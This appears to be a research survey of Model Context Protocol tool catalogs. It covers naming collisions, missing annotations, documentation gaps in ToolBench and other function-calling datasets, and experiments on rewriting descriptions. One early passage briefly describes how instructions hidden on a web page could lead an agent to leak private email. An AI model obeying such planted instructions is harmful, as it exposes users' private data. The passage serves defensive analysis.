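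Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which an agent's actions can leave the outside world in an inconsistent state, from duplicate payments to offers that someone acts on before the agent withdraws them. They then check whether the annotations can express what a host would need to prevent each one. They find that the annotations can do this only for duplicates, and only partly, through `idempotentHint`.

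The labels also describe each tool in isolation. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes dangerous when the agent also reads web pages written by strangers and has a tool that can send data out, because instructions hidden on a page could lead the agent to leak private mail. No current label marks a tool as giving access to private data. A draft proposal from GitHub and OpenAI would add labels for trust and sensitivity.

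Publishers can add their own labels to a tool entry in a field called `_meta`, without waiting for a new standard. A company that runs both the server and the host could use it to record how long a cancelled booking can be restored. Other hosts would ignore an unfamiliar label, so a publisher who wants models on all hosts to have that information still has to put it in the description.

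## Checking tool names for repetition and inconsistency

The protocol requires every tool to have a name, but developers can leave out the description and annotations. Researchers can therefore check names across a whole catalog for four faults, each of which needs a different test. The examples in this section are invented.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Same name on different servers | `search` for a shop and `search` for an email account | Match identical names across servers |
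| Different names for the same action | `delete_file` and `remove_document` | Compare what the tools do, using descriptions and schemas |
| Mixed styles on one server | `find_room_bookings` and `cancelRoomBooking` | Classify the format of each name and count the formats per server |
| Name milder than the action | `get_invoice`, which creates an invoice if none exists | Compare the verb with the effects in the code |

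### Repeated names in two surveys

Repeated names were the most common problem Wang and colleagues found. They counted 7,894 cases, which they report as about 73% of their 10,831 servers. They suggest that many developers reuse generic names from their own code, such as `read_file` and `get_data`.

As with their other counts, it is unclear whether the 7,894 cases are tools. If they are, they make up only about 11% of the roughly 73,000 tools that these servers probably offered. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they found repeated names. Their sorting procedure gives the model one tool at a time, but finding a repeated name requires comparing tools. They also don't report removing copied projects, each of which would repeat every name in the original.

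Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey from summer 2025 with a clearer method. The researchers launched servers from two directories, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. They dropped servers that failed or were empty, merged those with identical features, and kept 1,470. Among these they found name collisions between 775 tools, or about 6% of the 12,643 tools in one of their charts. The ten most common names were:

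| Tool name | Instances |
|---|---|
| `search` | 32 |
| `get_user`, `execute_query` | 11 each |
| `list_tables` | 10 |
| `update_task`, `generate_image`, `send_message` | 9 each |
| `execute_command`, `list_tasks`, `search_files` | 8 each |

The choice of unit, tools or servers, could explain much of the gap between 73% and 6%. Microsoft's 775 tools could be spread over as many as 775 servers, or 53% of all servers. Catalog size matters too, because a name is more likely to have a match in a larger catalog. Researchers comparing two catalogs should therefore draw samples of the same size from each.

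Neither percentage is the chance that a user will encounter a collision, which requires two servers with the same tool name in one host. Microsoft's counts allow a rough estimate. If $k_n$ servers use the name $n$, the expected number of names shared by two randomly chosen servers is

$$\frac{\sum_n \binom{k_n}{2}}{\binom{1470}{2}}$$

The ten names in the table contribute 843 pairs of servers. The other 660 tools contribute between 330 pairs, if each name occurs twice, and about 2,300, if each occurs eight times. Together, these make up 0.11% to 0.29% of the 1,079,715 possible pairs. Ten random servers form 45 pairs, so they would have between 0.05 and 0.13 collisions on average.

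Real users have a higher risk of duplicate tool names because they don't choose servers at random. Someone who connects two database servers, for example, is much more likely than average to end up with two tools called `execute_query`.

### Same names, different descriptions

Afsar found no close matches between tools on different servers when comparing names and descriptions together. The comparison covered 2,756 tools from the random sample of local servers, using a method that Afsar also applied to benchmark collections. It turns each tool's name and description into a list of weighted counts of words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that few tools use. The similarity between two lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine:

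$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Scores range from 0, when two texts have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. At a threshold of 0.70, 2.8% of tools had a near-duplicate on the same server, mostly within families such as `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`. No tool had a near-duplicate on a different server at any threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. Even among one author's 125 tools on seven servers, the highest cross-server score was 0.623.

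This result is compatible with thousands of repeated names, because the name is only a small part of the text. Suppose two tools are both called `search`. One has the description "Search the product catalog by keyword" and the other "Find messages in a Slack workspace". Including their names, the entries contain six and seven different words, with only "search" in common. Ignoring the weights and two-word phrases, their similarity is

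$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6 \times 7}} \approx 0.15$$

Microsoft's method would count these two tools as a collision, while Afsar's would treat them as clearly different. Both results would be correct.

Afsar's method can also miss tools that do the same thing. A tool called `delete_file`, described as "Erases a document permanently", shares no words with `remove_item`, described as "Wipe files from disk". Their score is 0, even though both delete files. Afsar acknowledges that the method compares wording, not meaning.

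The 0.0% is also weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because Afsar removed ten exact repeats of a name and description before comparing the rest. Tool names should be unique within a server, so those repeats probably came from different servers, though possibly from the same author.

The sample is also too small to reveal most pairs of copies. Suppose every one of the 7,258 servers in the sampling frame had exactly one near-copy. If the 195 working servers were a random draw from that frame, the expected number of complete pairs among them would be

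$$\frac{195^2}{2 \times 7{,}258} \approx 2.6$$

A sample like this would contain no pairs about 7% of the time, so the result is much better evidence against large families of near-identical entries than against scattered pairs. Afsar also cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found widespread copying of MCP code, and notes that developers may copy the code but rewrite the descriptions.

Finding different names for the same action requires comparing their meanings. Microsoft lists 23 similar names related to web search, including `web_search`, `search_web`, `search-web` and `websearch`. A script that splits names at punctuation and ignores word order would match the first three but miss `websearch`. A looser script might catch `websearch` but also include `google-play-search`, which probably searches an app store. A script can find candidates, but a person or a language model then has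 to compare the descriptions and schemas.

Microsoft points out that such overlap may do little harm if the tools behave alike, but can cause confusion when the user expects a particular one. For instance, `brave_web_search` and `tavily_web_search` presumably send the user's query to different companies.

A catalog can make the opposite mistake by merging different tools that share a name. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for shared agent infrastructure, warns that identical names do not mean the same party controls the tools. It recommends storing each tool's server and package version and not removing duplicates by name alone. Surveys should follow the same rule, or they could count 32 different `search` tools as one.

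### Loading servers with the same tool name

If a host loads two servers that each offer `send_message`, the model cannot choose between them, according to Microsoft. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raised an error in this case, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code added a prefix to each name. Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the same survey, report that model providers' interfaces also reject duplicate tool names.

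When two tools share a name, an error is inconvenient but safer than letting the host silently pick one. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies collisions as merge errors, because a call can go to the wrong server even when every server's entry is accurate. Checking servers one at a time can't reveal this fault. The risk is greater when a less trusted server shares a tool name, such as `delete_file`, with a trusted one.

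Prefixes are the usual solution. Anthropic's format is `mcp__<server-name>__<tool-name>`, where the server name is the one the user chose when registering the server, so the two tools could become `mcp__slack__send_message` and `mcp__email__send_message`. Cloudflare's *MCP client API* uses a connection ID instead. The ID is random by default, but a developer can choose a readable one to get names such as `tool_github_<name>`. A random ID prevents collisions but doesn't identify the service to the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK now also has an optional server prefix, according to the Korean edition of its guide, *모델 컨텍스트 프로토콜 (MCP)*.

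The current Model Context Protocol specification requires no particular method for distinguishing tools that share a name. It recommends that hosts do so, for example with a server prefix, but advises against relying on the name a server reports for itself, since two servers can report the same one. The previous revision, from November (Model Context Protocol, 2025), had the same name format rules but not this advice.

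A prefix distinguishes tools with the same name only if the host also uses it when calling them. Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that the coding application Cursor added prefixes but ignored them when calling a tool, so it always ran the first matching tool in its list.

### Official rules and mixed styles

The protocol had no rules for the format of tool names until its November 2025 revision, when Model Context Protocol (2025) listed naming guidance among the major changes. The proposal behind it, Model Context Protocol's *Specify format for tool names*, blamed the lack of a standard for "inconsistencies and confusion" and suggested a limit of 64 characters. The current specification recommends the following:

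- Names have 1 to 128 characters and are case-sensitive.
- They contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots.
- No two tools on the same server have the same name.

These naming rules are recommendations, so a server can ignore them and still conform. The length and character rules are easy to test automatically, and Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, part of the official Python toolkit, produces warnings for names that break them.

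Some model providers have stricter rules for tool names than the protocol does. In the forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, one developer says that OpenAI's interface doesn't accept dots, and another says that it rejected a 66-character name because its limit is 64. A host would therefore have to rename `admin.tools.list`, one of the specification's own examples, before sending it to an OpenAI model.

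Prefixes make the length limit harder to meet. A developer of Drupal, a system for managing websites, reported that its MCP software kept names within 64 characters but didn't allow for the prefix that Claude Code adds. One tool name, `tools_ai_agent_agent___add_default_information_tool`, has 51 characters, so any prefix longer than 13 characters would push it over the limit.

ToolUniverse, the scientific tool library mentioned earlier, automatically shortens tool names for MCP users. Its guide, *MCP Tool Name Shortening*, suggests registering the server as `tu` instead of `tooluniverse` to save ten characters. Shortening can solve the length problem, but it may also remove words that would help a model choose the right tool.

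The specification doesn't prevent a server from mixing naming styles. Its three examples of valid names are `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, so a server that used all three styles would comply. Wang and colleagues left format out of their list of faults because no standard existed at the time of their study, and the other large surveys don't report how many servers mix styles.

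A survey could measure inconsistency by sorting each server's tool names into formats, such as lowercase words with underscores or joined words with capitals. It should exclude single words such as `search`, which fit several formats. Mixing formats is usually a minor fault, but it can cause failed calls. If most of a server's names use underscores, a model might write `cancel_room_booking` when the real name is `cancelRoomBooking`, and the server would return an error for an unknown tool.

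A survey could also check for inconsistent verbs. If a server offers `get_user` and `fetch_team`, a model may treat `get` and `fetch` as different operations, even though the developer intended no difference.

### Verbs such as get, update and sync

The verbs in tool names are useful for sorting a large catalog when safety labels are missing. The November census by Pouryousef and colleagues, for example, relied on verbs when tools had no `readOnlyHint`. But a verb that implies reading is weak evidence that a call has no side effects.

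Some verbs in tool names are stronger evidence of what the tool does than others. A developer has little reason to put `delete` in the name of a tool that deletes nothing. But `get` often describes the result the caller wants, and the tool may have to change something to produce it. For instance, `get_messages` might mark every message as read.

The verb `update` tells the reader that a tool changes something, but not how much. A tool called `update_task` might move a deadline, overwrite all the notes, or assign the task to someone else and email them. Microsoft found this name nine times, and a model that learned what the tool does on one server could be wrong about what it does on another.

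The verb `sync` doesn't indicate which side changes. `sync_contacts` might copy new contacts from a phone to a company database, or it might make the two lists identical, which would also remove from the database any contact deleted from the phone.

A more specific name helps the model choose a tool but may still leave its effects unclear. Adobe's *Tool naming conventions* advises against `run`, `process` and `do_action` and recommends names such as `process_upload_queue`. From that name, the model can tell what the tool works on, but it can't tell whether the tool publishes the uploaded files, scans them for viruses or deletes them.

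To find names that understate what a tool does, researchers can pick out tools named with verbs for reading, such as "get", and search their code for writes, deletions and outgoing messages. Like comparing descriptions with code, this can miss changes made by a remote service. The Fudan study didn't report misleading names separately, so its results don't show how common they are.

A user's settings can also change what a tool does without changing its name or code. DBHub, a server for querying databases, has a tool called `execute_sql`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool runs any command the agent writes, including commands that change data, unless the user sets `readonly = true` in the configuration file.

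## Surveying function-calling catalogs built from web APIs

Before MCP existed, researchers who needed thousands of tools took them from web APIs. They compiled *function-calling catalogs*, collections of callable functions with descriptions, which developers use to train and test tool-using models. These catalogs have many of the same gaps as MCP tool entries. But the researchers who build them often remove or repair the worst entries first, so anyone surveying a catalog needs to establish which version they are measuring.

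### From a marketplace to training data

RapidAPI is a marketplace where developers offer web APIs, from weather to online shopping, that customers can try with a single access key. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used it to build a catalog called ToolBench, which contains 53,190 operations with their names, descriptions, parameters, sample code and example responses. Each operation corresponds to one MCP tool, although ToolBench calls it an "API" and uses "tool" for a provider's whole group of operations.

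The researchers then called the operations and dropped those that failed, responded slowly or returned error pages, which left 16,464. This tested whether a tool worked, so a working tool with an empty description could pass. ChatGPT wrote user requests for the remaining tools and searched for sequences of calls that would fulfil those requests. The researchers used the 126,486 successful sequences to train a model called ToolLLaMA.

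ToolBench is still in use. *ToolSense* (2026) describes a version with about 47,000 tools, closer in size to the original collection than to the filtered one.

Later catalogs follow the same pattern with more cleaning. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, started with 49,937 APIs, half of them from RapidAPI, and tested them every week. When a working API lacked basic documentation, they called it and used its responses to fill the gaps by hand. *PEToolLLM* (2025) removed RapidAPI tools with inadequate documentation, and *ToolGrad* (2025) filtered out poorly annotated ToolBench entries after finding names such as "test_v5" and "test_for_test".

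*Indexing the Unreadable* (2026) cleaned a collection drawn partly from ToolBench and dropped descriptions of fewer than about 15 tokens, such as "Retrieves an order". The same cutoff would probably exclude more than half of all MCP tools, whose descriptions have a median length of 10 tokens.

| Catalog | Before cleaning | Kept | Main reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 53,190 | 16,464 (31%) | Failed, slow or returned error pages |
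| Zhang and Zhu | 49,937 | 3,571 (7.1%) | Failed the weekly checks |
| *Indexing the Unreadable* | about 45,000 | 1,839 (4.1%) | No matching test question, near-duplicate, short or unclear description |

None of these percentages measures documentation quality, because most of the filters had other purposes.

### What the documentation leaves out

A ToolBench record printed in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) shows how little an entry can contain. The tool "Get Character By ID" requires a number called `id`, but the explanation of that parameter is empty. The record's text mentions options for limiting and skipping results, but its list of optional parameters is also empty. The record alone doesn't show where to find a valid ID or whether the two options exist.

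An explanation can also be present but wrong, and a script that counts empty fields would not catch the error. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for looking up a location's Walk Score. The explanation of its `format` parameter lists "movie, series, episode", evidently copied from a film database.

Guo and colleagues also checked 4,585 ToolBench tools for five kinds of information:

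- when to use the tool and when not to
- which values must come from another tool
- what the output contains
- which parameter values are valid
- which parameters belong together or exclude each other

The original descriptions covered each kind of information for fewer than 12% of tools. For usage guidance, this is close to the result of the MCP jury study, in which 89.3% of tools had inadequate guidance. The figures for dependencies are harder to interpret because many tools don't depend on any other. Even after a model trained for the purpose had rewritten the descriptions, only 30.0% mentioned values from another tool.

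Catalogs are difficult to compare because they store information in different fields. According to *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026), some entries have detailed input and output specifications, while others have only a general description or a piece of code. One entry from the Gorilla catalog lists its arguments as "N/A". A survey has to match up the fields first, or it will report some explanations as missing when they are stored elsewhere.

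### Agents with complete and incomplete entries

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, used ToolBench to measure how much missing documentation harms agents. Many of its entries were already incomplete, so they first had to create complete ones to compare against:

1. GPT-4o wrote test calls for the 3,225 tools in ToolBench's test set. Dropping the broken tools left 1,067 tools and 212 tasks.
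2. The researchers identified what each entry lacked and completed some entries by hand as examples.
3. GPT-4o completed the rest, using the original text and the tools' actual responses.
4. Nine models attempted the tasks with the full entries, then with tool descriptions, parameter explanations or both removed.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Full entries | No tool descriptions | No parameter explanations | Neither |
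|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
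| Average | 60.0 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 55.1 |

All nine models did worse when they had neither tool descriptions nor parameter explanations. For eight of them, removing the parameter explanations did more harm than removing the tool descriptions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what a tool does from its parameters, but can't infer from the tool's purpose which values a parameter needs.

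The sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction. GPT-4o's loss of 2.5 points is about five of the 212 tasks. Noise probably explains why two models scored higher with neither kind of text than with tool descriptions alone, and why Llama 3.1 8B improved when the tool descriptions were removed.

The drops may also look small because the models still had the tools' names. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function and argument names with uninformative ones, such as a numbered "func". Performance fell by about 3% on a set of tools with detailed descriptions, but to nearly zero on two sets of generic tools. A good name can therefore make up for a poor description, and a good description for a poor name, but an agent with neither may be unable to use the tool.

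ToolBench's scoring rules may also have hidden some failures. A model can pass a task by trying every tool, getting nothing useful and giving up, so it could receive credit even if the tools returned nothing useful because it sent them the wrong values.

The experiment doesn't show how much the gaps in RapidAPI's real documentation hurt agents' performance, because the original entries were not one of the four conditions. It also measured only whether agents completed tasks, so a call with an unwanted side effect would not have lowered the score. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at inferring missing details.

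### Repeated tools in test collections

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and UltraTool are collections of tasks for testing whether models call functions correctly. Afsar compared their tools with those from the random sample of MCP servers, and counted a record as a repeat if its name and description exactly matched those of an earlier record.

| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Share | Distinct tools |
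|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 6,002 | 68.8% | 2,724 |
| UltraTool, English | 14,084 | 12,052 | 85.6% | 2,032 |
| MCP tools | 2,766 | 10 | 0.4% | 2,756 |

Test collections repeat tools because they attach a list of tools to each task, so a tool offered in fifty tasks has fifty records. This repetition is not a flaw in the test. The exact share of repeated records also depends on which files a researcher counts, and seven of BFCL's twenty files had no tool lists.

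The repeats become a problem when someone calculates a quality rate from the raw records. If tool $i$ appears $n_i$ times, and $s_i$ is 1 when its entry has a fault and 0 otherwise, the raw rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

so the most repeated tools count the most. Suppose a collection has 100 distinct tools, ten of them without parameter explanations. One tool appears 201 times and the others once each, for 300 records in all. If the repeated tool is well documented, the raw rate is 10/300, or 3.3%. If it is one of the ten, the raw rate is 210/300, or 70%. The share of faulty tools is 10% in both cases.

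Counting repeated tools also makes a result look more precise than it is. UltraTool's 14,084 records contain 2,032 distinct tools, so treating every record as independent would make the margin of error about 2.6 times too narrow.

Removing only some duplicates can leave a large error. An earlier version of Afsar's analysis removed repeats within each file but missed repeats across files, which inflated one figure by fourteen percentage points. Two tools with the same name and description can also have different parameters, so a survey of parameter explanations should compare the input schemas before merging them.

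Removing exact repeats still leaves reworded versions of the same tool. At a threshold of 0.70 on the word-based measure described earlier, 16.7% of BFCL's distinct tools had a near-duplicate, nearly always in another task. The figure for UltraTool was 0.3%, lower than the 2.8% for MCP tools, so not all test collections have many near-duplicates.

### Turning API specifications into tools

Automatic conversion brings web API documentation directly into MCP. *From REST to MCP* tested this by converting 77 OpenAPI documents into servers, with one tool per operation, and trying 2,190 of the tools. Of these, 1,666 (76%) worked without changes. The failures came from 18 APIs and had five causes, and some tools failed for more than one reason.

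| Fault in the API document | APIs | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect login method | 8 | 416 |
| Incomplete or invalid server address | 7 | 149 |
| Unlisted header or token format | 5 | 121 |
| Login requirement missing for some operations | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 |

Notion's document, for example, left out a version header that its service requires, and GitLab's described a project ID as a whole number when the service accepts text.

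The researchers then built a repair program for the first three faults. It compares the API document with the provider's official documentation and prompts GPT-4.1 for the smallest correction. The program found 19 of 20 known faults, and 16 of its 19 corrections were right. Afterwards, 2,063 of the 2,190 tools worked (94.2%). The program needed few corrections because one fault often disabled a whole API. Stripe and GitHub accounted for 232 of the recovered tools. The program also broke ten tools that had worked.

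The 94.2% is weak evidence of the quality of the descriptions. In each test, a researcher told Claude which tool to call and what values to use, so a tool with no parameter explanations could pass. Developers usually notice a wrong login method because the call fails, but if an API document doesn't mention that an operation sends an email, the tool entry omits it too, without causing any error.

Conversion can also give agents dangerous tools that developers tend to leave out. The researchers compared 42 official MCP servers with the matching API documents and found that developers had exposed 19.4% of read operations but only 6.6% of delete operations. A one-to-one conversion includes every operation unless someone filters the list. API documents record each operation's request type, so a converter could label deletions as destructive. But the request type isn't enough to classify POST requests,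 which can run a harmless search or make a payment.

### Data collection by custom assistants

OpenAI's custom assistants, called GPTs, can use outside services through *Actions*, which also rely on descriptions of web APIs. OpenAI requires each Action to have a privacy policy, so researchers can compare what a tool does with its policy as well as its description.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) compared the data that Actions collect with their policies, category by category. Users would struggle to make this comparison because the interface did not show which Actions a GPT contained. Some policies were also unavailable. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found accessible policies for 92 of 109 outside domains. The other links included broken pages, company home pages and a placeholder that a developer had never replaced.

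*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) used the functional description instead of the policy, which is closer to the information an agent has. The researchers listed the types of data each function should need, based on its description, then intercepted the GPT's requests to see what it sent. If $P$ is the expected set and $A$ the actual one, their printed rule reports unwanted collection when $P \subseteq A$. Read literally, this flags a weather assistant that sends only the city, as expected, and misses one that sends an email address instead. The Fudan researchers' rule for side effects would work better, since it flags any type of data in $A$ that is not in $P$. Intercepting requests can also reveal data that a developer never declared, which a comparison of two documents would miss.

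### What cleaned catalogs may not teach

A model trained on cleaned catalogs may have had little practice with tools documented too poorly to use safely. None of these studies tests this directly, but it is plausible given how researchers build the training data.

For ToolBench, Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to include the required parameter values in each user request, and kept only successful sequences of calls. A model trained on those examples would rarely see a case where it should ask the user for a missing value, or stop because the catalog entry doesn't explain what a call will change. Zhang and Zhu went further and filled in the missing documentation. They also kept only APIs that need no access key, which probably excludes most tools that act on someone's account.

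The argument is weaker for models trained on ToolBench, because its filter left in many incomplete entries. Those models may have learned to guess from names and retry after an error. That is reasonable for a weather lookup, but a wrong guess about a payment or a deletion can do harm before an error appears, if one appears at all.

The closest available evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a small model on ToolBench tools. Its success rate rose from 37.4% to 40.0% on other ToolBench tools, but only from 54.1% to 55.0% on film and music services from a different collection. The improvement therefore transferred poorly to another catalog, though they did not vary how well the training tools were documented.

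Xiong and colleagues proposed training models on entries with parts of the text removed, but did not try it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests a different remedy, in which a system starts with little or no documentation and writes its own based on what happens when an agent uses the tools. A direct test of the inference would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with complete entries and one with incomplete ones, and compare how often each asks or stops when a new tool's entry omits a side effect.

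## Rewriting descriptions and testing whether agents do better

In the ToolBench experiment, agents completed fewer tasks when researchers removed text from complete entries. Other teams improved published descriptions and found that agents usually did better, though the gains varied widely between models and tasks. Related experiments on how models choose between tools found that models can call a tool more often when its description contains an unsupported boast than when it contains a useful explanation.

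### Rewriting 202 tools

Hasan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a 2025 benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains, including finance and web search. They worked in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 mini expanded each description to satisfy the jury's rubric, using the original text and the input schema. It left out examples, because a model that hasn't seen a tool run may make them up.
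2. The researchers wrote at least two tasks for each tool, one that should succeed and one that should fail or return nothing. They ran these tasks with Claude and saved the inputs and outputs.
3. GPT-4.1 mini combined its draft with the saved records.

The test runs could reveal limits that the original descriptions left out. For example, one tool for historical share prices returned nothing when the start and end dates were the same.

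The jury's median scores for the six components rose to between 4.7 and 5.0. This is weak evidence that the descriptions improved, because GPT-4.1 mini rewrote them to fit the rubric and was also one of the three jurors. Measuring whether agents complete more tasks is a much better test.

### Results for four models

An agent succeeds at a benchmark task only if its result passes every automatic check, and tasks have 3.3 checks on average. The researchers also counted the steps an agent took, such as its calls to the model.

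| Model | Success, original text | Success, new text | Change in points | Steps, original text | Steps, new text | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | +11.26 | 5.24 | 8.08 | +54.20% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.91% | 25.97% | +6.06 | 7.78 | 14.06 | +80.72% |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | +0.57 | 7.33 | 14.79 | +101.77% |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.58% | 21.21% | +5.63 | 9.46 | 6.97 | −26.32% |

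The paper's two headline figures are medians of these changes. With four models, the median is the average of the middle two:

$$\frac{5.63 + 6.06}{2} \approx 5.85 \text{ points} \qquad \frac{54.20 + 80.72}{2} = 67.46\%$$

The medians suggest a moderate gain with about two thirds more steps, but both varied greatly between models. GLM-4.5 took twice as many steps and gained almost nothing, while Qwen3-Next gained nearly six points and took fewer steps.

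GLM-4.5's two success rates cover different tasks, because it could not run the repository management tasks with the rewritten descriptions. In the other five domains, its successes rose from 54 to 56. The published results by domain also don't quite match the totals. Qwen3-Coder's successes with the original descriptions add up to 42, or 18.18%, but the published total is 19.91%. Using the lower figure would raise the median gain to about 6.7 percentage points.

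Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (the 16.67% reported in the paper). In three of them, the agent completed one fewer task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 on web search, successes fell from 15 to 10, but the new runs used a different search server. These declines are therefore weak evidence that fuller descriptions hurt performance.

The gains were also uneven. Finance has 40 of the 231 tasks but accounted for 33 of the 57 net additional successes across the four models. Browser automation had no net gain.

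### Three copied baselines

For GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, Hasan and colleagues took the baseline results from the benchmark's original paper because repeating those runs would have cost too much. Differences in setup or ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain some of the change. They ran both versions of the descriptions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, so they could compare its results task by task.

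Qwen3-Next completed 13 more tasks with the rewritten descriptions, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.02). The paper reports this p-value for the median gain of 5.85 points, but the paired data support it only for Qwen3-Next's gain of 5.63 points. Qwen3-Next received a shorter rewrite covering only purpose, usage guidelines and limitations, because the full version might not have fitted in its context, so the best-controlled result is for the shorter text.

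It is also the only one of the four results in which the average number of steps fell. Yet the paper reports elsewhere that 74.2% of Qwen3-Next's tasks took more steps than before. Both figures can be right only if the remaining tasks shortened by more than 12 steps on average, which seems unlikely when runs originally averaged 9.46 steps. So the evidence that better descriptions lead to longer runs comes mainly from the three models with copied baselines.

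### Which parts agents needed

To find out which components mattered, Hasan and colleagues tested shorter versions of the new text on five combinations of model and domain. They chose three where the full rewrite had helped and two where it had hurt. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and the last column gives the total successes across all 192 tasks.

| Text | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 | Successes |
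|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41 |
| Full rewrite | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 57 |
| Full rewrite without examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 52 |
| Purpose and usage guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 52 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 50 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 | 49 |
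| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 40 |

Examples are the easiest part of a description to drop. Removing them made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations, although agents succeeded five fewer times overall, which could reflect a small real loss. Descriptions with only the purpose and usage guidelines did as well as those with everything except examples, and in finance they did better than the full rewrite. Explaining the parameters in the description added little, probably because the model already receives their names and types in the input schema.

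No version was best everywhere. The researchers note that the best short version and the full rewrite solved somewhat different tasks, so running both could raise success on location tasks from 31% to 37.8%. Running both would be reasonable for looking up a route but risky for making a payment.

A newer study also finds that the best text depends on the model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 kinds of information in tool documentation, then added or removed one at a time for 26 office tools. Each change raised or lowered the success rate by an average of 6.34 percentage points. For 12 of the 17 kinds, the direction differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For instance, removing the labels for optional parameters lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude.

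Chance alone could produce nearly the same pattern. If none of the changes had any real effect, each result would be equally likely to go up or down, and all three models would agree only a quarter of the time. The expected number of disagreements would then be

$$17 \times \frac{3}{4} = 12.75$$

which is close to the 12 observed. Some of the differences between models may be real, but this count doesn't establish it. One more promising result is that adding conditions or restrictions on a tool's use raised GPT-4o's success in all three domains the paper reports, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. Only 2 of the 14 tool collections that Lu and colleagues examined contained such information.

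### The cost of longer descriptions

Longer descriptions add to the cost of every step. Suppose a host loads 40 tools, and rewriting lengthens their descriptions from 55 tokens to 300 on average. If the agent also goes from 5.24 steps to 8.08, as GPT-4.1 did, the descriptions alone use

$$40 \times 55 \times 5.24 \approx 11{,}500 \text{ tokens before} \qquad 40 \times 300 \times 8.08 \approx 97{,}000 \text{ tokens after}$$

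or more than eight times as many per task. The 67.46% increase in steps therefore understates the increase in text that the model has to process.

Limited context space may be a bigger difficulty than price, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) argues. Tool entries, the user's request, the model's reasoning and the tools' output all share the same context, so an agent with many servers can run out of room before it finishes a task. Hasan and colleagues ran into this limit. They shortened the text for Qwen3-Next and left out the browser tools' examples for every model because those examples were too long.

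Saving tokens justifies cutting examples and repetition, but not warnings. A warning such as "Emails a cancellation notice to every attendee" takes only about ten tokens and gives the model information that isn't in the input schema.

### Competing with equivalent tools

Wang and colleagues tested whether better descriptions make a model more likely to choose a tool. For ten types of server, a language model wrote several descriptions of the same code, each good or bad on one quality. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that the names couldn't influence the choice. GPT-4o mini then chose a tool for each of 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file." to requests with a full path and a reason.

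| Quality | Chosen with good text | Chosen with poor text | Difference in points | Difference, brief requests | Difference, detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (purpose and when to use) | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

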